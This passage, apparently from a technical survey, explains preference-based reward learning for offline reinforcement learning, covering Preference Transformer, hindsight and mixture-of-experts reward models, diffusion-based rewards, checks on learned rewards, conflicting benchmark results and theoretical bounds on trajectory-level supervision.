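All steps still count equally in the sum. The memory also has a fixed size, and the network rewrites it at every step. If a robot's fall at step 10 matters at step 90, the record of that fall must survive 80 updates. A transformer avoids this problem by connecting step 90 to step 10 directly.

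### Inside Preference Transformer

Kim and colleagues built Preference Transformer from two kinds of attention. Attention is an operation that computes a weighted average of the items in a sequence, with weights that depend on what the items contain. For a segment of $H$ steps, the model works as follows:

1. Embed the states and actions. A linear layer followed by normalization turns each state and each action into a vector of 256 numbers, which gives $2H$ vectors. The model then adds a learned vector that marks the position in time. The state and action of the same step share this vector.
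2. Run the causal transformer. This is the architecture of the GPT language models, in which a mask blocks all information from later steps. It outputs one vector per step, $x_1$ to $x_H$, and $x_t$ depends only on steps 1 to $t$.
3. Compute the rewards. Three linear maps turn each $x_t$ into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value. Queries and keys are vectors, but the value is a single number, $\hat r_t$, which serves as the reward for step $t$.
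4. Compute the importance weights. For each step $i$, the model multiplies the query $q_i$ with every key. The softmax function turns the $H$ results into positive weights that add up to 1. The importance weight of step $t$ is the average of the weights it receives from all $H$ queries:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \mathrm{softmax}\big(\{\langle q_i, k_{t'}\rangle\}_{t'=1}^{H}\big)_t$$

5. Score the segment. The weighted sum of rewards replaces the plain sum in the preference probability:

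$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t w_t^0\, \hat r_t^0\right)}$$

The attention in the fourth step has no mask, so $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, including steps after $t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends only on the current and earlier steps.

Unlike the standard model, this one weights steps unequally and lets rewards depend on earlier states and actions. Kim and colleagues note that it reduces to the standard model if each reward depends only on the current state and action and every weight equals 1.

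In the actual network, the weights add up to 1 across the segment, so equal weights would each be $1/H$ instead of 1, and the score would be the average reward rather than the sum. For 100-step segments, the rewards would have to be 100 times as large to produce the same probabilities. This doesn't affect the fit, but a return-conditioned policy takes a total reward as input, so its target return has to match the scale of the learned rewards.

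### An example with two short segments

For example, two segments might each have three steps. In segment A, a robot arm misses the can twice and then lifts it, and the model gives rewards of 0, 0 and 3. In segment B, the arm moves smoothly toward the can for two steps and then stops short, and the model gives rewards of 2, 2 and 0. The importance weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in both segments.

Those weights are averages over three queries. In segment A, for example, the queries might give the three steps weights of (0.15, 0.1, 0.75), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.05, 0.1, 0.85). The average for the last step is (0.75 + 0.8 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.8. The scores are then

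$$\text{A: } 0.1 \cdot 0 + 0.1 \cdot 0 + 0.8 \cdot 3 = 2.4 \qquad \text{B: } 0.1 \cdot 2 + 0.1 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 0 = 0.4$$

and the probability that a labeler prefers A is

$$\frac{e^{2.4}}{e^{2.4} + e^{0.4}} \approx \frac{11.02}{11.02 + 1.49} \approx 0.88$$

The weights also change how training distributes credit across steps. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to each reward is the standard gradient multiplied by $w_t$. If the labeler actually prefers B, the gradient is 0.88 × 0.8, or about 0.70, for A's last reward and about 0.09 for each of the first two, so training lowers all three rewards but the last one most. In the standard model, all three gradients would be equal.

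However, the labels don't determine how to divide importance between weights and rewards. Equal weights of 1/3, with rewards of (0, 0, 7.2) for A and (0.6, 0.6, 0) for B, give the same scores of 2.4 and 0.4, so both versions fit the comparison equally well. The difference matters because relabeling stores the rewards without the weights.

Kim and colleagues checked whether the learned weights are high at sensible moments. They plotted the weights for one successful and one failed segment from a large AntMaze dataset. The weight spiked when the robot turned toward the goal in the successful segment and when it flipped over in the failed one. They report that further videos show the same pattern. This is encouraging, but they do not report how often the spikes match what a labeler noticed.

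### How history-dependent rewards fit the policy

When a reward depends on the past but the policy and value function take only the current state as input, the same state can lead to different rewards that the value function cannot distinguish. Kim and colleagues tried to fix this by giving IQL the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input. With Preference Transformer, the average score then fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on locomotion. They suspect the cause was IQL's settings, which its developers had tuned for ordinary states.

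A Decision Transformer already receives some of the past steps that a history-dependent reward relies on, though it receives all of them only if its context window reaches as far back as the reward model's. It might therefore benefit more from such rewards than IQL does, but these experiments didn't include a Decision Transformer.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

Knowing the earlier steps doesn't correct for a bad decision that happened to turn out well. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a lottery. Buying a ticket looks like an excellent move in a clip that ends with a win, although it loses money on average.

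Their test case has a risky action that leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state otherwise, and a safe action that always leads to a neutral state. The safe action is better on average. In two of the four labeled comparisons, a lucky gamble beats the safe path. In the third, a lucky gamble beats an unlucky one, and in the fourth, the safe path beats an unlucky gamble.

Suppose a Markovian model starts with every reward at zero. Two comparisons raise the reward for the risky action relative to the safe one, and one lowers it. The fourth compares two gambles and has no effect, because the risky action appears on both sides and cancels out. Gao and colleagues trained the model 500 times. It fitted all four labels every time, yet in almost half the runs it gave the risky action a higher reward than the safe one. High accuracy on comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee that the rewards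 for individual steps are right.

Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL) makes each step's reward depend on the next $k$ steps while the model is learning from comparisons:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t \mid \sigma_{t:t+k})$$

The gamble can then have a high reward when the good state follows and a low one when the bad state does. To relabel the dataset, HPL averages the reward over the futures that could follow the current state and action. If the two rewards were 1 and −1, the average would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, below a reward of 0 for the safe action.

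Averaging over raw futures is impractical because each one is a long list of numbers. Gao and colleagues compress them with a variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks here:

- The encoder turns the next $k$ steps into a short code, $z_t$.
- The decoder reconstructs those steps from the code.
- The prior predicts which codes are likely, given only the current state and action.

These networks train on the unlabeled dataset, which shows how often each outcome really occurs. The reward model then learns from the comparisons with $z_t$ as an extra input. For relabeling, HPL draws $N = 20$ codes from the prior and averages the results:

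$$\hat r(s_t, a_t) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \hat r\big(s_t, a_t, z_t^{(l)}\big)$$

The stored reward depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markovian, even though the model learned it using information from future steps.

Their standard setting for $k$ is only 5 steps, or 0.15 seconds of video in the human-labeled locomotion clips. That may be enough to show that a foot has slipped, but not how most falls end. Larger values of $k$ generally improved results until the futures became hard to compress, after which performance fluctuated and declined. The average also reflects what the recorded agents did next. If most of them fumbled after a promising grasp, the grasp gets a low reward, even though a better policy could use it.

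Gao and colleagues trained their policies with temporal-difference methods. A return-conditioned policy might still gamble after this correction, because the averaging removes luck from the reward for the risky action but not from the reward for being in the good state. Lucky gambles could therefore still have the highest recorded returns, and a policy given a high target return would copy them.

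Mudit Verma and Katherine Metcalf's *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) also works backward from a finished clip. It uses a learned model of the environment to estimate how important each state was, and encourages rewards in proportion to that importance. Gao and colleagues group it with Preference Transformer as a weighted sum of non-Markovian rewards. However, it extends PEBBLE, an online method with a Markovian reward network, so the reward for a step may depend only on the current state and action, with the rest of the clip influencing it during training. Verma and Metcalf tested it in online learning with scripted labels, up to 40% of them deliberately wrong, so its value for offline relabeling is still unknown.

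### Separating states from actions, and labelers from each other

Preference Transformer puts states and actions into one sequence, while *PrefMMT* (2024) treats them as two kinds of data. One encoder processes the states and another the actions, so each can pick up patterns over time, such as a steady gait or a jerky series of motor commands. Cross-attention then relates the two sequences, taking queries from one and keys and values from the other. A mask limits it to the current and earlier steps. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this design and builds on it.

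In their formulas, the per-step reward depends on the current and earlier states and actions, and a segment's score is the plain sum of its rewards. This version has no importance weights, so none are lost in relabeling.

PrefMoE keeps this structure but replaces the single cross-attention part with four, called experts. Yuan, Wang and colleagues designed it for large pools of crowd labels, where people may apply different standards. One labeler might care most about a stable gait and another about speed, and a single model would have to average the two. In PrefMoE, each expert produces its own reward for every step, and a small network called the router decides how much each expert counts for the clip as a whole:

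$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\, \hat r_t^k(\sigma), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma) = 1$$

Suppose for simplicity that there are only two experts, and they give a fast but wobbly step scores of 2 and −1. If the router weights them 0.7 and 0.3, the reward is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. An extra term in the loss penalizes the router for relying on some experts more than others on average. Without it, one expert dominated within 1,000 passes through the data.

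The router receives the clip but not the labeler's identity, so when two people disagree about the same pair, it computes the same weights for both, and the model's prediction is still a compromise between them. The router can separate labelers' standards only if those standards go with different kinds of clips. Yuan, Wang and colleagues do find that PrefMoE's advantage over PrefMMT, measured with IQL policies, grows from negligible with 10 labelers to substantial with 100. That fits their explanation, but extra experts also give the model more capacity, and the comparison doesn't show which standard each expert learned.

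During training, the router computes its weights from the whole segment, so the reward for the first step can depend on how the segment ends. During relabeling, the model receives only a window of recent steps ending at the current one, so the stored reward does not depend on later steps.

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach to unreliable labels. An automatic matching procedure transfers its labels from a different task, so some are wrong, and a reversed label pushes the rewards for that pair in the opposite direction. For each step, the model outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution instead of a single number, and the variance represents uncertainty about the reward. This approach is better suited to doubtful labels than to disagreement between people who are each sure of their own standard.

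### A reward from a diffusion model

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, go back to a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but they change how it learns from preferences. They use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns to predict the random noise that someone has added to data. The prediction is accurate for data like its training examples and poor for unfamiliar data. Pang and colleagues turn the prediction error $e$ for a state and action into a number between 0 and 1:

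$$D(s, a) = \exp(-e)$$

Training raises $D$ for every step in preferred clips and lowers it for every step in rejected ones, by maximizing

$$\sum_{(s,a) \in \text{preferred}} \log D(s,a) + \sum_{(s,a) \in \text{rejected}} \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$$

The reward is $-\log(1 - D)$, averaged over 10 noise levels. At a single level, an error of 0.1 gives $D \approx 0.90$ and a reward of about 2.35, while an error of 2 gives $D \approx 0.14$ and a reward of about 0.15.

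This method doesn't solve credit assignment, although Pang and colleagues present it as learning directly from single steps. Each step gets its clip's label, so a stumble in a preferred clip counts as a positive example. As with the Markovian network, only the frequency of stumbles across many clips can correct this. The formula also doesn't account for which clips were compared with each other, so a poor clip that beat a terrible one counts as a positive example, just like a good clip that beat another good one.

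A second version, C-DPR, addresses the concern that a preference is only relative. It computes the prediction error twice, once with the condition "preferred" and once with the condition "rejected", and compares the two:

$$D^c(s, a) = \frac{\exp(-e^{+})}{\exp(-e^{+}) + \exp(-e^{-})}$$

This has the form of a Bradley-Terry probability for a single step. The reward still depends only on the current state and action, and training still treats each clip separately, so it does not use the pairing either.

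With IQL policies and crowd labels, DPR averaged 64.8 on locomotion after training on two comparisons, 76.9 on 50 and 78.8 on 2,000. Two comparisons contain little information about how a robot should run, so much of the score probably comes from IQL staying close to the recorded behavior. Pang and colleagues also tried C-DPR with the hybrid return-conditioned policy of Tu and colleagues, and the average changed little.

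### Size, training length and stopping

The published settings are small by current standards, and one graphics card is enough for all of them. Kim and colleagues trained Preference Transformer on 1,000 AntMaze comparisons in under 10 minutes. The table shows the settings Kim and colleagues used for Preference Transformer, Gao and colleagues used for three reward models, and Yuan, Wang and colleagues used for PrefMoE and an ensemble.

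| Reward model | Network | Learning rate | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian (Gao) | 2 hidden layers of 256 units for locomotion, 3 elsewhere | 0.0003 | 50,000 steps |
| Preference Transformer (Kim) | 1 layer, 4 attention heads, width 256 | 0.0001 | 10,000 steps |
| Preference Transformer (Gao) | 3 layers, 1 attention head, width 256 | 0.0003 | 100,000 steps |
| HPL (Gao) | 3-layer encoder, plus a reward network with 3 hidden layers of 256 | 0.0003 | 250,000 steps for the autoencoder, 100,000 for the reward |
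| PrefMoE | GPT-2-style transformer, 4 experts | 0.0001 at its peak | 10,000 passes |
| Ensemble of three MLPs | 3 hidden layers of 256 units each | 0.0003 | 10,000 passes |

The two Preference Transformer rows differ by a factor of ten in training length. Kim and colleagues say that more layers and more training can improve their model, and that they kept it small for speed. In the last two rows, a pass covers all the training comparisons once. With 1,800 comparisons in batches of 256, 10,000 passes take between 70,000 and 80,000 steps.

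Training for this long on so few labels risks overfitting. Kim and colleagues used batches of 256, so a dataset of 100 comparisons fits in one batch, and training can use each comparison 10,000 times. Yuan, Wang and colleagues held out 10% of the comparisons and kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on that 10%. Gao and colleagues used no such check for Preference Transformer. Holding out 10% works reasonably well with 2,000 comparisons, but with 100 it leaves only 10 for deciding when to stop.

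How long the reward model trains also affects the scale of its rewards. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps between scores. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a gap of 4 gives 0.02. Longer training can therefore inflate the rewards without changing any ranking. If the reward model is retrained, the old target return for a return-conditioned policy may no longer mean the same thing.

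The function applied to the network's output also affects performance. Gao and colleagues found that performance on some locomotion tasks dropped severely when the reward could be negative. These tasks end when the agent falls, so an agent that expects only negative rewards can get a higher total reward by falling early. For the hopper and the walker, they prevented negative rewards by putting a ReLU on the output of all three reward models they compared. They left the output unchanged for tasks that don't end early.

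On one hopper dataset, their Markovian model led to an IQL score of 64.3, against 11.6 in Kim and colleagues' experiments with the same human labels. Not all of this gain comes from the reward model, because their IQL policy also scored higher than Kim and colleagues' with the true reward, at 97.4 against 83.1. On the walker's medium-expert dataset, their Markovian score was lower, at 90.8 against 108.3.

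Rewards that can't be negative also affect a return-conditioned policy, because an episode's total reward can never fall as the episode gets longer. That is reasonable for a hopper that should stay upright, but in a maze that the robot should leave quickly, slow episodes could rank above fast ones.

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different starting points, whose outputs are combined. The three-network version in the table comes from RIME, a method for filtering bad labels that Yuan, Wang and colleagues adapted to offline data. During training, RIME temporarily reverses a label if the ensemble gives it a probability below 0.1%, and leaves out other labels that are too doubtful. On clean data the filter made results worse, because it removed close comparisons whose labels were correct and informative.

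Even without a filter, disagreement between the members shows where the rewards are guesses. Each member's outputs have an arbitrary zero point and scale, so they need to be centered and rescaled before they are compared or averaged. With a few hundred comparisons, a sensible starting point would be three small Markovian networks and three copies of Preference Transformer, all using the same held-out 20% of comparisons to decide when to stop training. Training all six would take about an hour at the speeds Kim and colleagues report.

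## Testing the learned reward before it is used

Six reward models trained on the same comparisons produce six different sets of rewards, and if the dataset has no true reward, there is no ground truth for choosing among them. Some checks are still possible, but they test different properties, so a reward model can pass one and fail another.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The easiest check is accuracy on held-out pairs, measured as the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the labeler's preferred clip gets the higher score. Accuracy on the training pairs is no substitute. Tu and colleagues stopped training once their models matched more than 96.8% of the training comparisons, which limits overfitting, but a network can reach such a figure partly by memorizing pairs. Clips from the same episode look alike, so the held-out clips should come from episodes not used in the training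 pairs.

Labelers' mistakes limit the accuracy a reward model can reach when tested against their choices. If each labeler picks the better clip 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two labelers agree on 82% of pairs, and a perfect reward model matches 90% of the labels. An accuracy of 85% would then be very good. Without a second labeler's judgment on some of the pairs, nobody can tell whether 85% is close to the limit or far below it.

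Two hundred held-out pairs may be too few to choose between two reward models. Suppose one model gets 160 of the 200 pairs right and the other gets 150. If exactly one of them is right on 30 pairs, the first model is right on 20 of those and the second on 10. If the two models were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

The test for Preference Transformer should measure accuracy on held-out pairs both with and without the model's importance weights, because relabeling drops them. In the earlier three-step example, segment A has the higher weighted score, 2.4 to 0.4, but segment B has the higher plain sum, 4 to 3. A return-conditioned policy would be trained on the plain sums, so a large drop in accuracy without the weights means that the stored rewards have lost much of what the model learned.

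High accuracy does not guarantee that the learned reward is correct. In the lottery example of Gao and colleagues, a model fitted every label but still often gave the wrong action a higher reward. Random pairs are also often easy, since almost any model can tell a running robot from a fallen one. A policy given a high target return depends on how the learned reward ranks good episodes, so accuracy on pairs of good clips matters more than overall accuracy.

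### Plotting the reward along an episode

Plotting the learned reward over time can reveal errors within a clip that accuracy doesn't show. The usual method is to run the reward model on a few episodes whose good and bad moments are obvious on video. Kim and colleagues plotted the reward for a failed maze run in which the robot struggled to get out of a corner and then flipped over. The reward stayed low during the struggle.

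Tu and colleagues made the same kind of plot for a simulated hopper that fell after 712 steps. The reward from a Markovian network followed the jumps, the landings and the final fall, while Preference Transformer's reward barely responded to them, which is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues' work would suggest. For the first 600 steps, Preference Transformer's reward repeated every 200 steps, the length of the training clips. Tu and colleagues attribute this to how they applied the model to longer episodes. Held-out accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because held-out clips are also 200 steps long. The plotted episodes should therefore be full length.

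It is also easy to give the learned reward too much credit when reading a plot, because someone who sees a spike will usually find something in the video to explain it. A fairer test is to have one person mark the important moments on the video before anybody looks at the curve. Even then, a plot of one episode is little help in judging the reward's overall level, because the reward can rise and fall at the right times and still be too high throughout a bad episode.

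### Disagreement within an ensemble

The reward models in an ensemble have different zero points and scales, but their disagreement can be measured without rescaling by counting how often they rank pairs of clips differently. This works on unlabeled clips, so it can cover the whole dataset, including behavior that no labeler saw.

Agreement among the three networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they all learn from the same labels. If the labelers overlooked unsteady landings, none of the networks will learn to penalize them. Because the networks share the same design, they may also extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

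Disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Yuan, Wang and colleagues tested an ensemble-based label filter on five tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The filter tended to remove close but correct comparisons, and it lowered success on three of the five tasks. Someone should look at the flagged pairs before deleting them.

### Ranking whole trajectories

Another check is to have a person rank 20 full episodes from best to worst, then count how many of the 190 pairs the learned returns put in the same order. This is probably the most relevant check for a return-conditioned policy, because the policy learns from total returns. It again measures a kind of accuracy, but over episodes of up to 1,000 steps instead of clips of 100 or 200.

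Checking how the learned reward ranks whole episodes can expose an error that comparisons of equal-length clips can't detect. Those comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every reward, but the constant affects how episodes of different lengths rank. Suppose episode A lasts 400 steps with an average learned reward of 0.5, and episode B lasts 1,000 steps with an average of 0.3. Their returns are 200 and 300, so B ranks higher. Subtracting 0.4 from every reward changes no prediction about equal-length clips, but the returns become 40 and −100, so A ranks higher.

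The effect of a constant offset in the learned reward depends on the dataset. The HalfCheetah medium dataset has 1 million steps in 999 trajectories, so nearly every episode runs to the 1,000-step limit and the constant is harmless. The Hopper medium dataset has the same number of steps in 2,186 trajectories, averaging about 457 steps. Most of these end in a fall, so a constant that favors long episodes happens to help, though it would not in a maze.

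The ranking check does not measure where in an episode the reward falls. A reward model could put all of an episode's reward on the first step and still pass perfectly. A Decision Transformer may tolerate this better than a temporal-difference method would, judging by Chen and colleagues' delayed-reward experiment, which used true rewards.

### Do history-dependent rewards give better policies?

Published comparisons mostly judge reward models by the scores of the policies trained on them. This requires a simulator and a true reward, which most people relabeling their own data don't have. The scores also depend on the quality of the policy learner, so they don't measure the quality of the reward alone.

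The main evidence for history-dependent rewards comes from Kim and colleagues. They trained IQL policies, eight runs per dataset, on rewards from a Markovian network, an LSTM and Preference Transformer, with the task's own reward as a reference:

| Tasks | Labels | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze | scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
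| Locomotion | human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Locomotion | scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Robosuite | human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| Robosuite | scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

The AntMaze result is solid. With human labels, Preference Transformer led on all four datasets, and on one of the medium mazes it scored 65.3 against 19.4 for the Markovian network, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 9.2. It also led the Markovian network with scripted labels, so the advantage can't come only from people judging clips by their history. (One scripted entry has exactly the same mean and spread for the LSTM and Preference Transformer, 66.13 and 3.36, which may be a copying error.)

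The locomotion result is much weaker than it appears from the averages. With human labels, Preference Transformer leads the Markovian network by 21.3 points on average, but 18.2 of those points come from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, where Preference Transformer scored 84.5 and the Markovian network scored 11.6. The Markovian network's score had a standard deviation of 30.3. Eight runs would give roughly that mean and standard deviation if seven scored zero and one scored 92, so the Markovian reward may have produced a good policy once and failed completely in the other runs.

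With scripted labels, the LSTM has a higher average locomotion score than Preference Transformer, but again only because of one dataset, hopper-medium-expert. Preference Transformer scored 39.1 there and the LSTM 86.0, with standard deviations of 29.3 and 37.9. Even IQL with the true reward had a standard deviation of 41.5 on this dataset, so the policy learner causes much of this noise. On the other three datasets, Preference Transformer averaged 93.8 and the LSTM 85.5.

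On Robosuite the differences are small, and a Markovian network scored highest on one of the four human-labeled datasets.

In a blind test, Kim and colleagues also watched pairs of AntMaze runs from policies trained on different rewards, and they more often preferred the policy trained with Preference Transformer. This test is useful because it doesn't rely on the hand-coded reward. But the same researchers had supplied the labels, so it measures agreement with their own preferences. They also skipped pairs in which both robots failed.

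Tu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. On medium-replay locomotion data with crowd labels, a Markovian network led to better scores and steadier training than Preference Transformer. They report this result as training curves, without final scores. They apparently used their own hybrid version of the Decision Transformer, which makes this the closest of these comparisons to the return-conditioned setting. They chose Markovian networks for all their other experiments.

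### Comparing the studies on the same datasets

Three other studies help clarify this. The Uni-RLHF benchmark tested a Markovian network and a transformer using 2,000 crowd-labeled comparisons per dataset. Pang and colleagues reprint its scores and add their own runs of the same two models. Yuan, Wang and colleagues compared a Markovian network with PrefMMT and their own PrefMoE. All three studies include IQL policies and four hopper and walker datasets that Kim and colleagues also used, so the published scores can be averaged over the same tasks. The table separates hopper-medium-replay from the other three datasets. "History" stands for Preference Transformer or a similar model, except in the last row, where it is PrefMMT.

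| Study | Labels | Hopper-medium-replay: Markovian | Hopper-medium-replay: history | Other three: Markovian | Other three: history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 100 or 500, researchers | 11.6 | 84.5 | 79.4 | 83.5 |
| Uni-RLHF | 2,000, crowd | 87.1 | 22.7 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Pang and colleagues | 2,000, crowd | 91.7 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Yuan, Wang and colleagues | 2,000, crowd | 27.5 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 86.3 |

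The last three rows use the same crowd-labeled source and the same policy algorithm, yet the Markovian score on hopper-medium-replay ranges from 27.5 to 91.7. The transformer scores 22.7 in one run and 88.8 in another of nominally the same method. Implementation details matter more here than whether the reward can use history.

On the other three datasets taken together, history-dependent models lead in every row, by between 2 and 9 points. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because in the Uni-RLHF scores and in Pang and colleagues' runs the lead comes from hopper-medium-expert, while on walker2d-medium-replay the transformer was more than 10 points behind. Setting aside one dataset after seeing the results is also a questionable way to find a pattern.

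PrefMoE's reported gains are large partly because the Markovian baseline is weak. Over six locomotion datasets, Yuan, Wang and colleagues report averages of 60.7 for the Markovian network, 77.4 for PrefMMT and 84.3 for PrefMoE. The Uni-RLHF scores for a Markovian network on the same datasets average 81.2. Against the Uni-RLHF average, PrefMoE's lead shrinks from 23.6 points to 3.1, and PrefMMT falls behind.

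Their AntMaze results support Kim and colleagues. The averages over two mazes were 25.6 for the Markovian network, 48.6 for PrefMMT and 55.0 for PrefMoE. Their text puts PrefMMT slightly ahead of PrefMoE on the medium maze, but their table has PrefMoE ahead, 65.1 to 60.4. On the MetaWorld tasks, the averages were 62.7, 73.4 and 74.6, in the same order. The Markovian network scored highest on the window-closing task, which they describe as a uniform movement that labelers hardly disagree about.

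### What could explain the conflict

Whether history-dependent rewards help depends partly on the type of task. They helped in mazes in both studies that tried them, but made little reliable difference in running. Pang and colleagues also found some evidence that locomotion doesn't need history. With IQL, their two diffusion rewards, which use only the current step, averaged 78.8 and 79.3 over nine datasets, while their transformer averaged 71.5 and their Markovian network 72.7.

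The comparison between reward models also depends on the policy learner. In the Uni-RLHF scores, the transformer reward model scored 4 points below the Markovian one with IQL, but 20 points above it with TD3BC, a temporal-difference method with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. When Pang and colleagues repeated the TD3BC test, the transformer's lead was only 6 points. With Tu and colleagues' hybrid policy, replacing the Markovian reward with the better diffusion reward raised the average from 81.5 to 82.5, though the score fell by 12 points on one dataset and rose by about 8 on two others. None of these studies tested a plain Decision Transformer with both kinds of reward.

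Label quality is another possible cause. Kim and colleagues had a few hundred consistent labels, while the crowd datasets have 2,000 inconsistent ones. Yuan, Wang and colleagues found that bad labels reduce PrefMMT's performance more than that of simpler models. For every extra 10% of labels they reversed, PrefMMT's score fell by about 6.8 points, PrefMoE's by 3.4, and that of an ensemble of Markovian networks with a label filter by 2.5. With 30% reversed, the filtered ensemble scored 59.8 and PrefMMT scored 57.0. So a transformer may be the better choice only when the labels are careful.

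Segments also differ in length, with 100 steps in Kim and colleagues' work and 200 in the crowd datasets. A transformer's reward depends on how its window fits the episode. A Markovian network has no window, so it avoids this source of error.

Scores on hopper-medium-replay may vary so widely because of the reward's zero point. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, and Gao and colleagues found that negative rewards on such tasks can ruin a policy. Two teams could train equally accurate reward models and get very different scores because one team's rewards were below zero. This explanation fits the results, but none of the studies tested it.

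The reported spreads come from retraining with different random seeds on one fixed set of labels, so more runs of this kind wouldn't show how much the result would change if the labelers had seen a different 100 pairs. With so few labels, that effect could be large.

A policy can also score well when its learned reward is bad. Pang and colleagues took rewards learned from offline datasets and used them to train PPO, an online algorithm whose agent can try any action. On the HalfCheetah medium-expert dataset, IQL with a Markovian reward had reached a normalized score of 91.5. With the Markovian reward for that dataset, PPO's average return was −2,570, compared with 1,819 with the true reward. The offline policy had stayed close to the sensible behavior in the recorded data, so the reward's errors did little damage there. A return-conditioned policy is probably protected in the same way, so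 its score would be an equally poor test of the reward.

### When labels on whole trajectories are enough

Experiments leave open whether judgments of whole trajectories can, in principle, replace a reward for each step. Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that they can under certain conditions.

They start with an easier kind of label than a comparison. Each of $n$ recorded trajectories has $H$ steps and comes with one number, which on average equals its total reward. Their algorithm, OPAC, looks for a per-step reward that explains these totals and a value function consistent with that reward. Among the candidates that fit, it prefers ones that are pessimistic about the current policy, and then it improves the policy. The gap between the resulting policy $\bar\pi$ and the best one $\pi^*$ is, ignoring logarithmic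 factors, at most on the order of

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\bar\pi) \lesssim H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. $C$ measures how well the recordings cover what the best policy does. If the best policy takes some action in some state in 40% of its episodes and the recordings contain it in 10%, the ratio is 4, and $C$ is the largest such ratio over all states, actions and steps.

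The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The true reward for a step depends on the current state and action, and the reward model is able to represent it.
- The value model can represent the values of the policies it evaluates, and can still do so after an update with any reward under consideration.
- The trajectories are independent samples from one recording policy, and $C$ is finite.

When the data are comparisons, Ren and Xie fit Bradley-Terry preferences between whole trajectories instead of fitting totals. The dependence on $H$, $C$ and $n$ stays the same, apart from constants from the preference model. So in principle, using comparisons instead of numerical scores loses surprisingly little.

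Those constants can be large, though. In a similar theorem by Tu and colleagues, one constant is the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve. For the Bradley-Terry model, it is about 57 if trajectory returns differ by up to 4, and about 22,000 if they differ by up to 10. When labelers would pick one trajectory practically every time, the label gives almost no information about how much better it is. Comparing close alternatives or using shorter clips avoids this. The theorem by Tu and colleagues also assumes a pessimistic choice of reward that they don't use in practice.

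Having no step rewards adds a factor of $H$ to the bound, and Ren and Xie prove that this factor is unavoidable in the worst case. Their hard example has only two actions, no randomness in the environment and good coverage, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining $H$ rewards into one label. By the formula, getting within 10% of the maximum possible return with $H = 100$ and $C = 2$ takes about 2 million trajectories, leaving out constants. Far fewer are enough in practice, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what makes the problem harder than for deciding how many labels to collect.

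Suppose a trajectory counts as a success only if every step is correct, and all other trajectories count as equal failures. Ren and Xie show that any offline method may then need a number of trajectories that grows like $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With two equally common actions per step, each correct action appears in half the recordings, but a run of 20 correct actions appears in only about one in a million. Ren and Xie also identify an intermediate group of goals that are manageable because the final outcome preserves enough of the difference between step rewards.

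If labelers judge only whether the can ended up in the bin, two failed clips always tie, so the comparisons contain no information about partial progress. Instructions to favor the clip that gets closer, like the tie-breakers Kim and colleagues used, keep the problem in the easier category.

The theory doesn't cover the full relabeling procedure. It concerns rewards that don't depend on history, comparisons between whole trajectories, and a pessimistic temporal-difference method. A return-conditioned policy can fail even when all the assumptions hold, because $C$ can be small when no recorded trajectory is good from start to finish. Doing well on such data requires stitching together good parts of different trajectories.

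### A checklist

Most of these tests take minutes once the reward model exists. The quickest is to watch the ten episodes with the highest learned returns, because the policy is meant to imitate those episodes when it is given a high target return.

| Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Watch the ten highest-return and ten lowest-return episodes | Obvious failures near the top, or good episodes near the bottom |
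| Measure accuracy on held-out pairs from unused episodes | No better than a one-line rule, such as picking the robot that moved farther |
| Measure it again on pairs in which both clips are good | Accuracy close to 50% |
| For models with importance weights, repeat with plain sums | A clear drop in accuracy |
| Group held-out pairs by predicted probability | Clips given a 90% chance win far less often, so the gaps between rewards are too wide |
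| Plot full-length episodes after someone has marked the key moments | A flat curve, no response to a fall, or a pattern that repeats at the clip length |
| Count how often ensemble members pick different clips | Frequent splits among the best episodes |
| Rank 20 whole episodes by eye and by learned return | The learned order follows episode length more closely than quality |
| Add a constant to every reward and rank again | The order changes, so someone has to choose the zero point deliberately |
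| Retrain on a random half of the labels | Different episodes come out on top |

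## Writing the rewards into the dataset

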